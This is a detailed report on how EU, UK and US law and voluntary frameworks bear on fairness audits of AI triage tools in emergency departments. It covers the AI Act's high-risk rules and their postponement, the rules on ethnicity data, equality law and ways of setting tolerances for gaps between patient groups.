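Unlike any US federal statute, the EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, names emergency triage. It lists patient triage systems as "high-risk" and will require developers to check them for bias. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed those duties in July 2026. As of December 2026, fairness audits in EU hospitals therefore still rest on older law, mainly data protection, medical-device rules and the ban on racial discrimination. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its strongest legal reason to audit is the Equality Act 2010, under which a court has faulted a police force for not checking its software for bias.

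### How the AI Act classifies triage tools

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds its own triage model is both. Most duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those with a purpose listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of that list covers software that evaluates emergency calls, software that dispatches or prioritises emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

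The drafting is clumsy because, read literally, it concerns the "dispatching" of triage systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) clarify the ordinary cases with examples. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. A program that listens to an emergency call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening condition is also high-risk, but one that only transcribes the call is not. Appointment schedulers and estimates of healing time for bed planning are not high-risk either. By the same reasoning, an admission forecast that only bed managers see would probably not be high-risk.

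It is less clear whether point 5(d) covers triage tools in general practice. The point covers emergency triage, but a tool that directs patients to self-care, a routine appointment or the emergency department combines emergency triage with ordinary scheduling. The guidelines don't address such tools. They are also not binding, and the Commission still presented them as a draft in September 2026, two months after its consultation closed.

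A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a nurse confirm each recommendation, because the European Commission looks at the tool's purpose, not how closely people supervise it. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), profiling includes automated prediction of a person's health. A risk score makes such a prediction, so it has little chance of qualifying.

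### When the tool is also a medical device

A triage tool can also be high-risk because it is a medical device. According to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if a notified body (an independent assessor) has to approve it. In practice, these are roughly the devices in class IIa and above. EU device law puts software in class IIa or higher if clinicians use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A score that predicts intensive care from a patient's vital signs very likely meets that description.

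Lawyers disagree about whether such a tool is high-risk on both grounds. The answer affects hospitals because the two grounds have different start dates and only Annex III systems need the fundamental rights impact assessment described below. The draft guidelines can be read either way. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) takes the view that both apply in parallel. The 2026 amendment gives this some support, since it requires providers of systems that fall under both grounds to use the device approval procedure. That settles who examines the product, but not which date applies to the hospital. Hospitals would be prudent to plan for the earlier date and do the impact assessment.

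By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements device makers can skip because device law already gives equal protection. According to Lölfing, a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and move the AI requirements into ordinary device approval. Error rates by patient group would remain just as useful as evidence under either change, though the file they belong in may change.

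### What the developer must show

Article 10 of the EU AI Act contains the duties closest to a fairness audit. The provider must examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 10 puts particular emphasis on systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Triage software easily becomes such a system. If nurses usually accept the urgency level it recommends, and the developer later retrains the model on the levels nurses recorded, the model learns to repeat its own mistakes.

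The data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional characteristics of the place where the tool will run, according to *Article 10*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision with a summary. A developer might train a model on MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston database, and sell it to a hospital in Lisbon. The two cities have different patients. Boston nurses record ESI levels, while Portuguese departments commonly use the Manchester scale. People without insurance in Boston may also come to the emergency department for problems that a Lisbon patient would take to a health centre. The Act allows American training data, but the provider would need test results from Portugal or a good argument that the Boston results apply there.

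Article 10 leaves the auditor to decide which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and how large a disparity to tolerate. European standards bodies are supposed to supply some of that detail, and their delay is one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing the duties.

The requirements for accuracy reporting are more concrete. The provider's instructions for use must state the tool's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, "when appropriate", the tool's performance for specific groups of patients. That phrase gives a reluctant provider some room to leave out group results, though it is difficult to think of a triage tool for which they would be inappropriate. The technical documentation must also cover accuracy for specific groups. Regulators can demand this documentation, but a hospital may never see it unless its contract requires the provider to share it.

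Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system. A nurse must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of the risk of trusting it too readily, and override it. An auditor can check this only if the software stores the tool's recommendation and the nurse's final decision separately, but some records systems keep only the final triage level.

### What the hospital must do

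As a deployer, a hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell patients when an Annex III system helps staff make decisions about them. Six months of logs may cover very few urgent patients from a small group, so a hospital planning an audit should keep them longer, as far as data protection law allows.

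The hospital must report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the definition, which covers death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Makers of medical devices already report physical harm under device law, so for these products the AI Act requires only reports of fundamental rights breaches. An unlawful gap in undertriage between ethnic groups could therefore be reportable even if nobody has yet traced a death or injury to it.

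A hospital can also take on the provider's duties by accident. If staff use a general-purpose language model to assign triage levels, the hospital has given the model a new, high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original developer would normally have to cooperate and share documentation, but the 2026 amendment exempts developers that clearly specified that customers must not turn their system into a high-risk one. If the developer is exempt, the hospital would have to show that the training data were suitable without knowing what data were used.

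Public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using an Annex III system. *Recital 96* lists healthcare among those services, so many private hospitals will have to do one too. The assessment describes how and how often staff will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also covers how people will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how patients can complain. The hospital then notifies the national authority of the results. Since July 2026 it can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.

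The Act does not require a hospital to measure error rates for this assessment, so a hospital could fill in the form with general statements about bias. A useful assessment would include the provider's error rates by group, list the groups missing from them, and give a date by which the hospital will have its own figures.

### The postponement and tools already on the market

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the amendment on June 16, 2026, with 174 abstentions. The new dates are:

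- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, 12 months later than planned

These dates cover the classification rules, the provider's duties and the hospital's duties, including the impact assessment.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Applying the duties anyway would have raised costs sharply without making clear what compliance meant. This is a fair reason to delay Article 10, because a developer that must show its data are "sufficiently representative" needs some idea of how an assessor will judge them, and 27 countries might have judged them differently. It is a weaker reason to delay duties that need no technical standard, such as training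 the staff who oversee a tool or keeping its logs.

Critics object more strongly to the rule for older systems. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Critics call this a loophole, because a company could sell a triage tool to one clinic in November 2027 and then to hundreds of hospitals over the following decade. The delay also enlarges the exempt group by adding the systems sold in the meantime.

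Supporters of the exemption can answer that a product which was lawful when a hospital bought it should not suddenly become unlawful, and that the hospital may have no quick replacement. The exemption is also limited, because providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. Tools sold only to private clinics have no final date. The 2030 deadline will probably apply to tools in many public hospitals, but a hospital with an unusual legal form might dispute whether it is a "public authority" or one of the "bodies governed by public law", a term the Act uses elsewhere.

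For fairness, the worst feature of the exemption is that it gives developers a reason not to fix biased models. Suppose an audit in 2029 finds that a model undertriages one group, and the developer could fix this by retraining it on a better outcome. Retraining might count as a significant change in design and make the model subject to every duty in the Act, whereas leaving it alone would keep it exempt. Hospitals can reduce the problem by writing the Article 10 and accuracy-reporting duties into purchase contracts now, with a clause that requires the developer to correct gaps.

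In the meantime, the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to healthcare. It bans indirect discrimination, which is close to what US law calls disparate impact. A hospital may not use a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a patient presents facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. EU law on age and disability discrimination deals mainly with employment, so national law decides most such questions in healthcare.

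### Ethnicity data and the GDPR

An auditor needs to know patients' ethnicity to find out whether a tool undertriages an ethnic minority. The GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so comparing men with women requires little beyond the protection that health records already need. Disability is health data, which a hospital holds to treat the patient. Processing ethnicity is harder to justify, because clinicians can seldom argue that they need it for treatment.

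The existing exceptions are poorly suited to audits. Patients can give explicit consent, but someone with chest pain is poorly placed to consider a form about algorithmic bias, and patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. Research exceptions vary between countries, and a hospital's routine check may not count as research. Guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the prohibition, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait receive the same protection as data that state it.

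The prohibition exists because governments in Europe have used population registers to find and persecute minorities, and because a list linking ethnicity to illness would be dangerous if it leaked. But without data on ethnicity, a hospital can undertriage a minority for years and have no figures that show it.

### The new legal basis for bias detection

The AI Act originally eased this conflict only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved the provision to a new Article 4a and extended it to hospitals and other deployers, and to systems that are not high-risk. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, so hospitals can already rely on it, more than a year before the duties on bias begin. Article 4a permits deployers to use the provision but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

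A hospital may use special-category data only so far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Undertriage plainly affects health. In January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping the strict standard and drawing the limits clearly. All of the following conditions apply as well, on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules:

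- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the hospital limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the hospital documents that access
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them
- the hospital deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
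- its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked

The condition on other data affects two parts of an audit differently. Measuring undertriage by ethnicity requires linking real patients' ethnicity to their outcomes, because synthetic patients can't reveal a gap that nobody has yet measured. But a test that changes the ethnicity in an invented case and reruns a language model needs no personal data, so a hospital would have trouble showing that real ethnicity records were strictly necessary for it.

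The ban on access by other parties will cause the most practical trouble. A hospital that sends its records to the developer or a university for analysis would probably break it. The amendment does not specify whether a contractor working strictly on the hospital's instructions counts as another party. It is safer to run the analysis on the hospital's own computers and release only summary tables, with figures for very small groups removed. The ban also makes it harder for hospitals to pool patient records, which is one of the better ways to study small groups.

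A hospital that deletes its audit file after fixing a gap can't use the file to check whether the gap returns. It can keep the analysis code and summary tables, and justify a new data extract for each later check. If the hospital lawfully records ethnicity for another purpose, it can keep that record under the legal basis for that purpose and has to delete only the audit copy.

Article 4a also does not help where the data was never collected. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race, and French hospitals do not routinely record either.

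### Equality law in the UK

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Scotland and Wales. Under section 19, a hospital indirectly discriminates against a patient if a practice it applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, the patient suffers that disadvantage, and the hospital cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Intention is irrelevant, which differs from the position under HHS's July 2026 rule on Title VI.

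A patient claiming indirect discrimination does not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to show the reason and could use statistics to prove the disadvantage. *Essop* was an employment case, but the same definition of indirect discrimination covers services. The ruling suits claims about AI because often neither the patient nor the hospital can say why a model scores one group lower.

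The tool in the earlier example flags 87% of urgent white patients and 70% of urgent Black patients. A Black patient whom it wrongly left unflagged could use these figures to show a disadvantage. The hospital would then have to show that its threshold is proportionate, whereas under the old Title VI test the regulator had to find a less harmful alternative. British courts do not accept saving money alone as a sufficient aim.

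Public bodies, including National Health Service (NHS) trusts, have a further duty under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers how they make decisions and does not guarantee any result. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. This finding did not require proof that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, which the court thought understandable, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

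An NHS trust that buys a triage tool relying on the developer's assurances is in much the same position. It should get results for each patient group before it decides, test the tool on its own patients, and reconsider the question as the evidence changes. A private company has the same duty when it carries out public functions for the NHS.

In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. Gender reassignment remains a separate protected characteristic, so an audit that breaks down results only by sex does not show how a tool treats transgender patients.

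Ethnicity is easier to study under UK data law than under EU law. The UK kept the GDPR's restrictions after leaving the EU, but a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a trust use ethnicity data where necessary to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. Under this condition, the trust can't use the data to make decisions about particular patients, and it must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. UK law has no blanket ban on access by other parties like the one in Article 4a. NHS emergency departments also record ethnicity routinely, though not always completely or correctly.

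### UK device and NHS requirements

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates triage software that qualifies as a medical device. The British rules derive from older EU directives and put much clinical software in class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The same triage tool might therefore need a notified body's approval in Ireland but not in Great Britain. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes, and Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so an auditor should establish which approval a product relies on. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

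The NHS in England adds its own safety standards for health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to identify and control clinical hazards. Under DCB0160, the organisation that uses the software has to do the same for its own setting, with a qualified clinician in charge, a hazard log and a written safety case. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and usability and accessibility.

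None of these rules expressly requires error rates by ethnic group, and a product that performs well only on average can meet them all. But a hazard log is a convenient place to record a fairness risk. A trust could enter "the tool undertriages patients who need an interpreter" as a hazard, with a severity, a named owner and a measurement to repeat. In its evidence standards for digital products, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) asks developers to consider health inequalities and bias, but those standards are not law.

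### One tool in three hospitals

Suppose a hospital in Texas, a public hospital in Lyon and an NHS trust in Birmingham install the same risk score in January 2027. An American company trained it on American records. The score uses age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and active medical problems to recommend an ESI level.

| | Texas | Lyon | Birmingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal reason to audit in 2027 | Section 92.210, because the tool uses age and sex | The ban on indirect racial discrimination, and the GDPR's impact assessment | The public sector equality duty |
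| Outside review of the product | By the FDA, unless the decision-support exemption applies | By a notified body, if class IIa or above | Possibly none, if class I |
| Ethnicity data | Usually on file; privacy law allows use for quality checks | Not routinely recorded; Article 4a would govern their use | Usually on file; the equality-monitoring condition allows their use |
| An unintended racial gap | Federal action is unlikely, and the reach of Section 1557 is disputed | Unlawful unless justified | Unlawful unless justified |
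| Main document | Inventory of tools and record of efforts to reduce risk | Data protection impact assessment now; fundamental rights assessment when the AI Act applies | Equality analysis and hazard log |

Birmingham has to act first, because its duty applies to the decision to buy the tool. It should ask the company for error rates by ethnicity, sex, age and disability, and then run the tool silently on its own patients, since American results may not hold for those of Pakistani or Caribbean descent. It also has to work out how ESI levels correspond to its own triage categories, because a mismatch could look like a fault in the model.

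In Texas, the hospital would begin with its inventory and its reasons for using age and sex, then compare error rates by race, language and disability as well. If it found a racial gap like the one in the example, a federal case under Title VI would be unlikely, but the hospital would still need to record its response for section 92.210.

The Lyon hospital could have the same gap and not know it. Its auditor can compare patients by sex, age and disability straight away, and perhaps by need for an interpreter or country of birth, provided the hospital treats those two as potentially sensitive. None of these categories would show that a French-speaking patient born in Lyon is Black. The auditor should state that race was not tested, so that nobody assumes a clean result covers it, and should ask the company for the figures from Texas and Birmingham.

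If the company retrains the model because of those figures and releases the new version in 2029, that could count as a significant change, and the AI Act's duties would then apply at once in Lyon. The uncorrected version could stay in use there until August 2030 without meeting those duties.

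## Ethical standards, audit frameworks and tolerable gaps

No US, EU or UK law sets a numerical limit on the gap in errors between groups of patients. A hospital has to choose its own tolerance, which depends on what it thinks triage is for. Several organisations have published voluntary frameworks for auditing medical AI, but these mostly cover method and rarely suggest a limit.

### Four principles of triage

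In an ordinary emergency department, triage decides who waits, but seldom who goes without care. People justify the order of the queue by medical need, the greatest benefit, equal regard for every patient, or extra weight for the worst off. These principles usually, but not always, produce the same order.

In this invented example, one treatment room is free and two patients are waiting. An 82-year-old woman with end-stage lung disease is struggling to breathe. Her chance of dying tonight is 30% if she waits half an hour and 28% if a doctor sees her now. A 45-year-old man who sleeps rough has a fever and a fast pulse. His chance of dying is 12% if he waits and 4% if he goes first.

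- On medical need, the woman goes first because she is sicker.
- On greatest benefit, the man goes first. Seeing him now cuts his risk by 8 percentage points, while seeing her now cuts hers by 2.
- On equal regard, neither patient's age, housing or insurance may count. In its strictest form this means going by order of arrival or drawing lots. Most departments follow a milder form, in which medical differences decide and irrelevant traits do not.
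- On extra weight for the worst off, the answer depends on how staff judge who is worst off. The woman is worse off tonight, but the man has had fewer years and probably harder ones.

In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel treat "sickest first" as one version of helping the worst off, and criticise it for ignoring how much each patient would benefit. The Emergency Severity Index combines need with benefit, because its second question is whether waiting would be dangerous for the patient.

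The principles also differ on which errors are worst. If need comes first, the worst error is undertriaging the sickest patients, and overtriage matters only when it delays someone sicker. If the aim is the greatest benefit, the seriousness of either error depends on its consequences, so undertriaging the man would be worse than undertriaging the woman, and many false alarms in a crowded department could do more harm than one missed case. Under equal regard, any error that falls more often on one group for no medical reason is wrong. If the worst off get extra weight, undertriaging an already disadvantaged patient is worse than undertriaging anyone else.

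These views lead to different choices between tools. The table shows how many urgent patients in each of two groups are flagged by the invented tool from the first section and by three possible replacements. All four tools raise the same number of false alarms.

| Version | Flagged in group 1 | Flagged in group 2 | Total missed | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 52 of 60 (87%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 | 17 points |
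| Retrained | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 16 | 15 points |
| Rebalanced | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 | 0 |
| Levelled down | 42 of 60 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 | 0 |

If every miss does equal harm, someone who wants the greatest benefit will choose the retrained version. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off will choose the rebalanced version if group 2 is the disadvantaged group. The levelled-down version helps nobody, since it misses ten more patients in group 1 and as many as before in group 2. Yet an audit that measured only the gap would pass it and fail the retrained version, which is better than the current tool for both groups. A tolerance therefore needs a minimum sensitivity for every group as well as a limit on the gap.

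### What the voluntary frameworks ask auditors to do

The guidance US hospitals are most likely to encounter was issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. As *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) summarises it, hospitals should obtain the vendor's bias-testing data, test the tool on local data and keep auditing it for bias after deployment, more closely if it directly affects patient care. The guidance leaves many details to the hospital, so an auditor has to look elsewhere for specific measures and limits.

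CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for clinical decision support recommends comparing error rates by characteristics such as age, gender, race, insurance and health condition, before and after deployment, but sets no benchmark for these comparisons. For a related test of how well a tool performs at new sites or in different demographic groups, it suggests, as an example rather than a universal threshold, a difference of no more than 5–10% in accuracy or calibration slope (a measure of whether predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious).

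Overall accuracy is a poor basis for limiting gaps between groups in triage, because most patients are not urgent. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might each have 100 urgent cases and the same number of false alarms. If the tool finds 87 of the urgent patients in one group and 70 in the other, its accuracy differs by 17 patients in 1,000, or 1.7 percentage points. The tool would meet a 5% limit on the accuracy gap despite a 17-point gap in sensitivity.

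CHAI has a separate, much stricter version of its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis prediction. It includes a measure called the equality of opportunity difference, which "must be equal to 0 to be fair". Researchers normally use that name for the gap in sensitivity between groups, and chance alone will nearly always produce some gap in real data. CHAI also describes the measure as if the same proportion of each population should receive the favourable outcome, which is a different test and a bad one for triage, because a group with more sick patients should have more patients flagged. The sepsis version is more useful where it suggests checking whether data are missing more often for some groups, and searching automatically for groups that nobody listed in advance but in which the model does badly, such as patients with cirrhosis.

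The STANDING Together recommendations concern the data behind a tool. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 cover how to document a health dataset and 11 cover how to use one. The documentation should state which groups are missing and why, how the curators combined ethnic categories, and how the population or medical practice changed over time. Developers should identify the groups at risk of worse outcomes in advance and evaluate the tool for each group. An auditor could apply these recommendations directly to a model trained on MIMIC-IV-ED. The data end in 2019 and lack language records for patients who went home, so the developer cannot have checked the model fully by language. A developer that cannot meet a recommendation should explain why and treat the omission as a possible source of harm.

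Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out the most complete procedure in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (2022). The auditor defines the tool's purpose, maps how it fits into care, collects the relevant documents, and lists the ways it could fail and how serious each would be. Testing then includes reviewing individual errors, comparing subgroups and trying to make the tool fail. The subgroups should include more than demographic groups. In a related study, software that detects hip fractures did very well overall but made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. In triage, comparable groups might be patients on beta blockers, whose pulse may stay slow when they are very ill, or patients who cannot describe their symptoms.

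Other published guidance is less specific to audits. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, recommends that developers identify sources of bias early, collect data on patients' characteristics and evaluate the tool for bias. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, and a 2025 extension, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models. Auditors can use these checklists to see what a vendor's published study left out. The World Health Organization (WHO) named inclusiveness and equity among its six principles for health AI in 2021. In 2024 it recommended that governments require independent audits after the large-scale release of large multimodal models, which include many of the latest language models.

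Individual researchers have been more willing to set numbers. In addition to their 5-point limit on the sensitivity gap, Alamoudi and colleagues would investigate if sensitivity in any group fell below 80%. This minimum would catch the levelled-down tool above. They also compare groups defined by more than one characteristic. In their invented example, sensitivity is 90% for white patients in the least deprived areas and 69% for minority patients in the most deprived areas, a gap of 21 points. When the same patients are grouped by ethnicity alone, the gap is 13 points, and by deprivation alone it is 7 points. They caution that combined groups are often too small for firm conclusions.

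*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) proposes pass/fail thresholds, set before testing, for five aspects of a clinical AI tool, including equity. Setting them in advance is good practice, but the proposal comes from one independent researcher and has no professional consensus behind it.

| Framework | Results by patient group | Numerical limit on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Implied by the bias audits | None |
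| CHAI tests for decision support | Recommended before and after deployment | 5–10% in accuracy or calibration slope, as an example |
| CHAI tests for sepsis prediction | Recommended | Zero, for one measure |
| STANDING Together | Required for groups identified in advance | None |
| Medical algorithmic audit | Part of the testing stage | None |
| FUTURE-AI | Part of the bias evaluation | None |
| TRIPOD+AI | Required for key subgroups, with confidence intervals | None |
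| WHO guidance on large multimodal models | Recommended in published audits, for example by age, race or disability | None |
| Alamoudi and colleagues | Recommended, including for combined characteristics | 5 points in sensitivity, with a minimum of 80%, as an example |

### Setting a tolerance from clinical harm

None of these numbers takes account of what happens to a patient whom the tool misses. A hospital can do so with a simple calculation:

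Largest acceptable gap = acceptable extra risk of serious harm ÷ chance that an undertriaged patient suffers serious harm

Suppose a hospital decides that group membership should not add more than 0.25 percentage points to an urgent patient's risk of serious harm. If its clinicians estimate that 5% of undertriaged urgent patients come to serious harm because of the delay, the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity between groups is 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If they estimate 20% for suspected heart attacks, the largest acceptable gap for those patients falls to 1.25 points. A single tolerance for all complaints may therefore be too loose for the most dangerous ones.

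The hospital should set the acceptable risk per patient rather than as a yearly number of harmed patients, because a yearly number would protect the smallest minorities least. If each under-triaged urgent patient has a 5% chance of harm, a limit of one extra harmed patient a year would allow a 5-point gap in a group with 400 urgent patients, but a 50-point gap in a group with 40.

The estimate of harm is the weak part of this method, because few hospitals know how often undertriage injures patients. Incident reports miss many cases, and a patient who deteriorates in the waiting room might have deteriorated even with correct triage. If the plausible harm rate ranges from 2% to 10%, the same calculation gives tolerances from 12.5 down to 2.5 points. A cautious hospital would use the 2.5-point tolerance and revise it as it reviews more cases.

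### Setting a tolerance from human triage

A hospital can also compare the tool with its own nurses. For tools that prioritise patients, CHAI suggests a non-inferiority assessment, which tests whether the tool is worse than clinicians by more than a margin fixed in advance. A fairness auditor would run this comparison separately for each group and check that the gap between groups is no wider than when nurses do the triage.

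Published figures cannot replace local measurement. In the experiment with filmed cases, nurses undertriaged Hispanic patients 6 percentage points more often than white patients. In the study of children's mental health visits, the difference in undertriage between Spanish- and English-speaking families was 2.1 points. The two studies covered different groups and defined undertriage differently, so a hospital could justify very different tolerances depending on which study it used as a benchmark. The hospital should assess its nurses and the tool on the same patients, against the same reference standard.

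Critics can fairly object that this standard is too low. If nurses already undertriage one group, a tool could do the same and pass the audit. Software may make the problem harder to escape, because individual nurses differ, while the same model repeats its error on every shift and in every hospital that buys it. Staff may also question a score less readily than a colleague's judgment.

The usual reply is that a tool that narrows a gap is an improvement, even if some gap remains. Suppose nurses undertriage 24% of urgent patients in one group and 18% in another, and the tool would reduce these rates to 20% and 16%. The gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to 4. A hospital that rejected the tool because the remaining gap is unfair would leave more patients in both groups undertriaged.

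I think the reply justifies adopting that tool, but not stopping there. The hospital also has to consider alternatives that a comparison with current practice leaves out, such as a retrained model or quicker access to interpreters, and ask whether they would do better. The reply also fails if the tool narrows the gap by missing more patients in the better-served group. A sensible rule would let a hospital introduce a tool that narrows the gap and does no worse than its nurses for any group, but would still require the tool to reach the harm-based tolerance by a fixed date.

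### Setting a tolerance with patients

Clinicians can estimate how often a delay causes harm, but they have no special authority over how much extra risk a group of patients should bear. A local panel that includes patients can help decide how much is acceptable. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community health centres, refers them to the American Hospital Association's guide to patient and family advisory councils. Many hospitals already have such a council, but it may include few of the people most at risk, so the hospital should also recruit patients who use interpreters, disabled patients and others the tool might serve badly.

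The STANDING Together project offers a workable model for the process. Its organisers piloted the survey with patients, explained technical ideas in short videos and paid patient representatives to attend the final meeting. Participants voted separately, then voted again after the organisers revised the proposals in response to comments. At the final meeting, an item needed 70% support, and the group had to discuss it again if 10% or more abstained. But only about 16% of survey participants were members of the public, and participation fell from 194 people in the first round to 71 in the third. A hospital that wants patients to have real influence should reserve a larger share of places for them and keep the process short.

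The question the panel is asked matters as much as who sits on it. Few people can say whether a 5-point difference in sensitivity is acceptable. They can more easily discuss a statement such as "of every 100 seriously ill patients who need an interpreter, the tool would miss five more than it would among 100 English speakers, and about one in 20 of those missed would come to serious harm". The panel should also hear about the drawbacks of a stricter limit, such as longer waits caused by false alarms. Its members should later see the audit results, including any breach of the limit they chose.

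An unlawful gap remains unlawful even if a panel approves it. A hospital can also steer a panel by choosing its members or the options it considers. Publishing the options, votes and reasons makes this harder. The audit plan should also state who investigates if the tool exceeds the tolerance, how soon they do so, and at what point the hospital switches the tool off.

### What a small hospital can do

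Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them could conduct an independent bias audit. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked it for bias. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same audit, since hospitals rely on state licensing agencies to vet physicians and could rely on a similar body to vet AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do this, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that the industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. A central laboratory could compare error rates across large groups of patients far better than a small hospital can, but it could not observe how local staff use the tool.

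In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI, which it has tried to keep manageable for hospitals. The certification is open to critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural hospitals that receive special Medicare funding, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive that it had decided against prescribing who sits on a governance committee because staff at some hospitals fill several roles, such as a chief operating officer who also fixes the boiler. This flexibility makes certification easier to obtain but less informative. Certification covers the hospital's processes, so it does not show that a particular triage tool works equally well for different groups.

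A small hospital can start by deciding which tools to spend its limited time on. CHAI provides a form for rating a tool's risk by factors such as how directly it affects patients, whether an expert reviews its output and how much time staff have to correct a mistake. A tool that recommends triage levels would rate high on the first factor, even if a nurse confirms every level. A chatbot that books routine appointments would usually rate lower.

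Most of the remaining work is best done before the hospital signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes assessment questions for vendors and sample contract language. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) provides a pre-purchase equity checklist and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. Runquist notes that the supporting evidence mostly concerns bias against Black patients. The hospital should ask how many urgent patients each group included and how many the tool missed, because a sensitivity of 90% is unreliable if it comes from ten patients. Hospitals with little bargaining power can ask jointly, through a purchasing group or regional network, and share the cost of a statistician.

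After installing the tool, a small hospital will rarely have enough cases to test a numerical tolerance. If it has 12,000 emergency visits a year, 1% of patients become critically ill and 8% of those prefer Spanish, it will see about ten critically ill Spanish speakers a year. One extra miss would lower the measured sensitivity for this group by 10 percentage points. Two clinicians can instead review every patient the tool rated non-urgent who then died, needed intensive care or had an emergency transfer to a larger hospital. Transfers matter because small hospitals often send their sickest patients elsewhere. The reviewers would record each patient's language, disability, age, sex and race, and look for a shared cause, such as symptoms lost in translation.

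If the vendor cannot supply results by group, the hospital can decline to buy the tool or use it only to raise a patient's urgency. The second option prevents the software from lowering a sick patient's urgency, but it will produce more false alarms. Patients in a group that the tool often fails to flag will also still wait longer as others move ahead of them.

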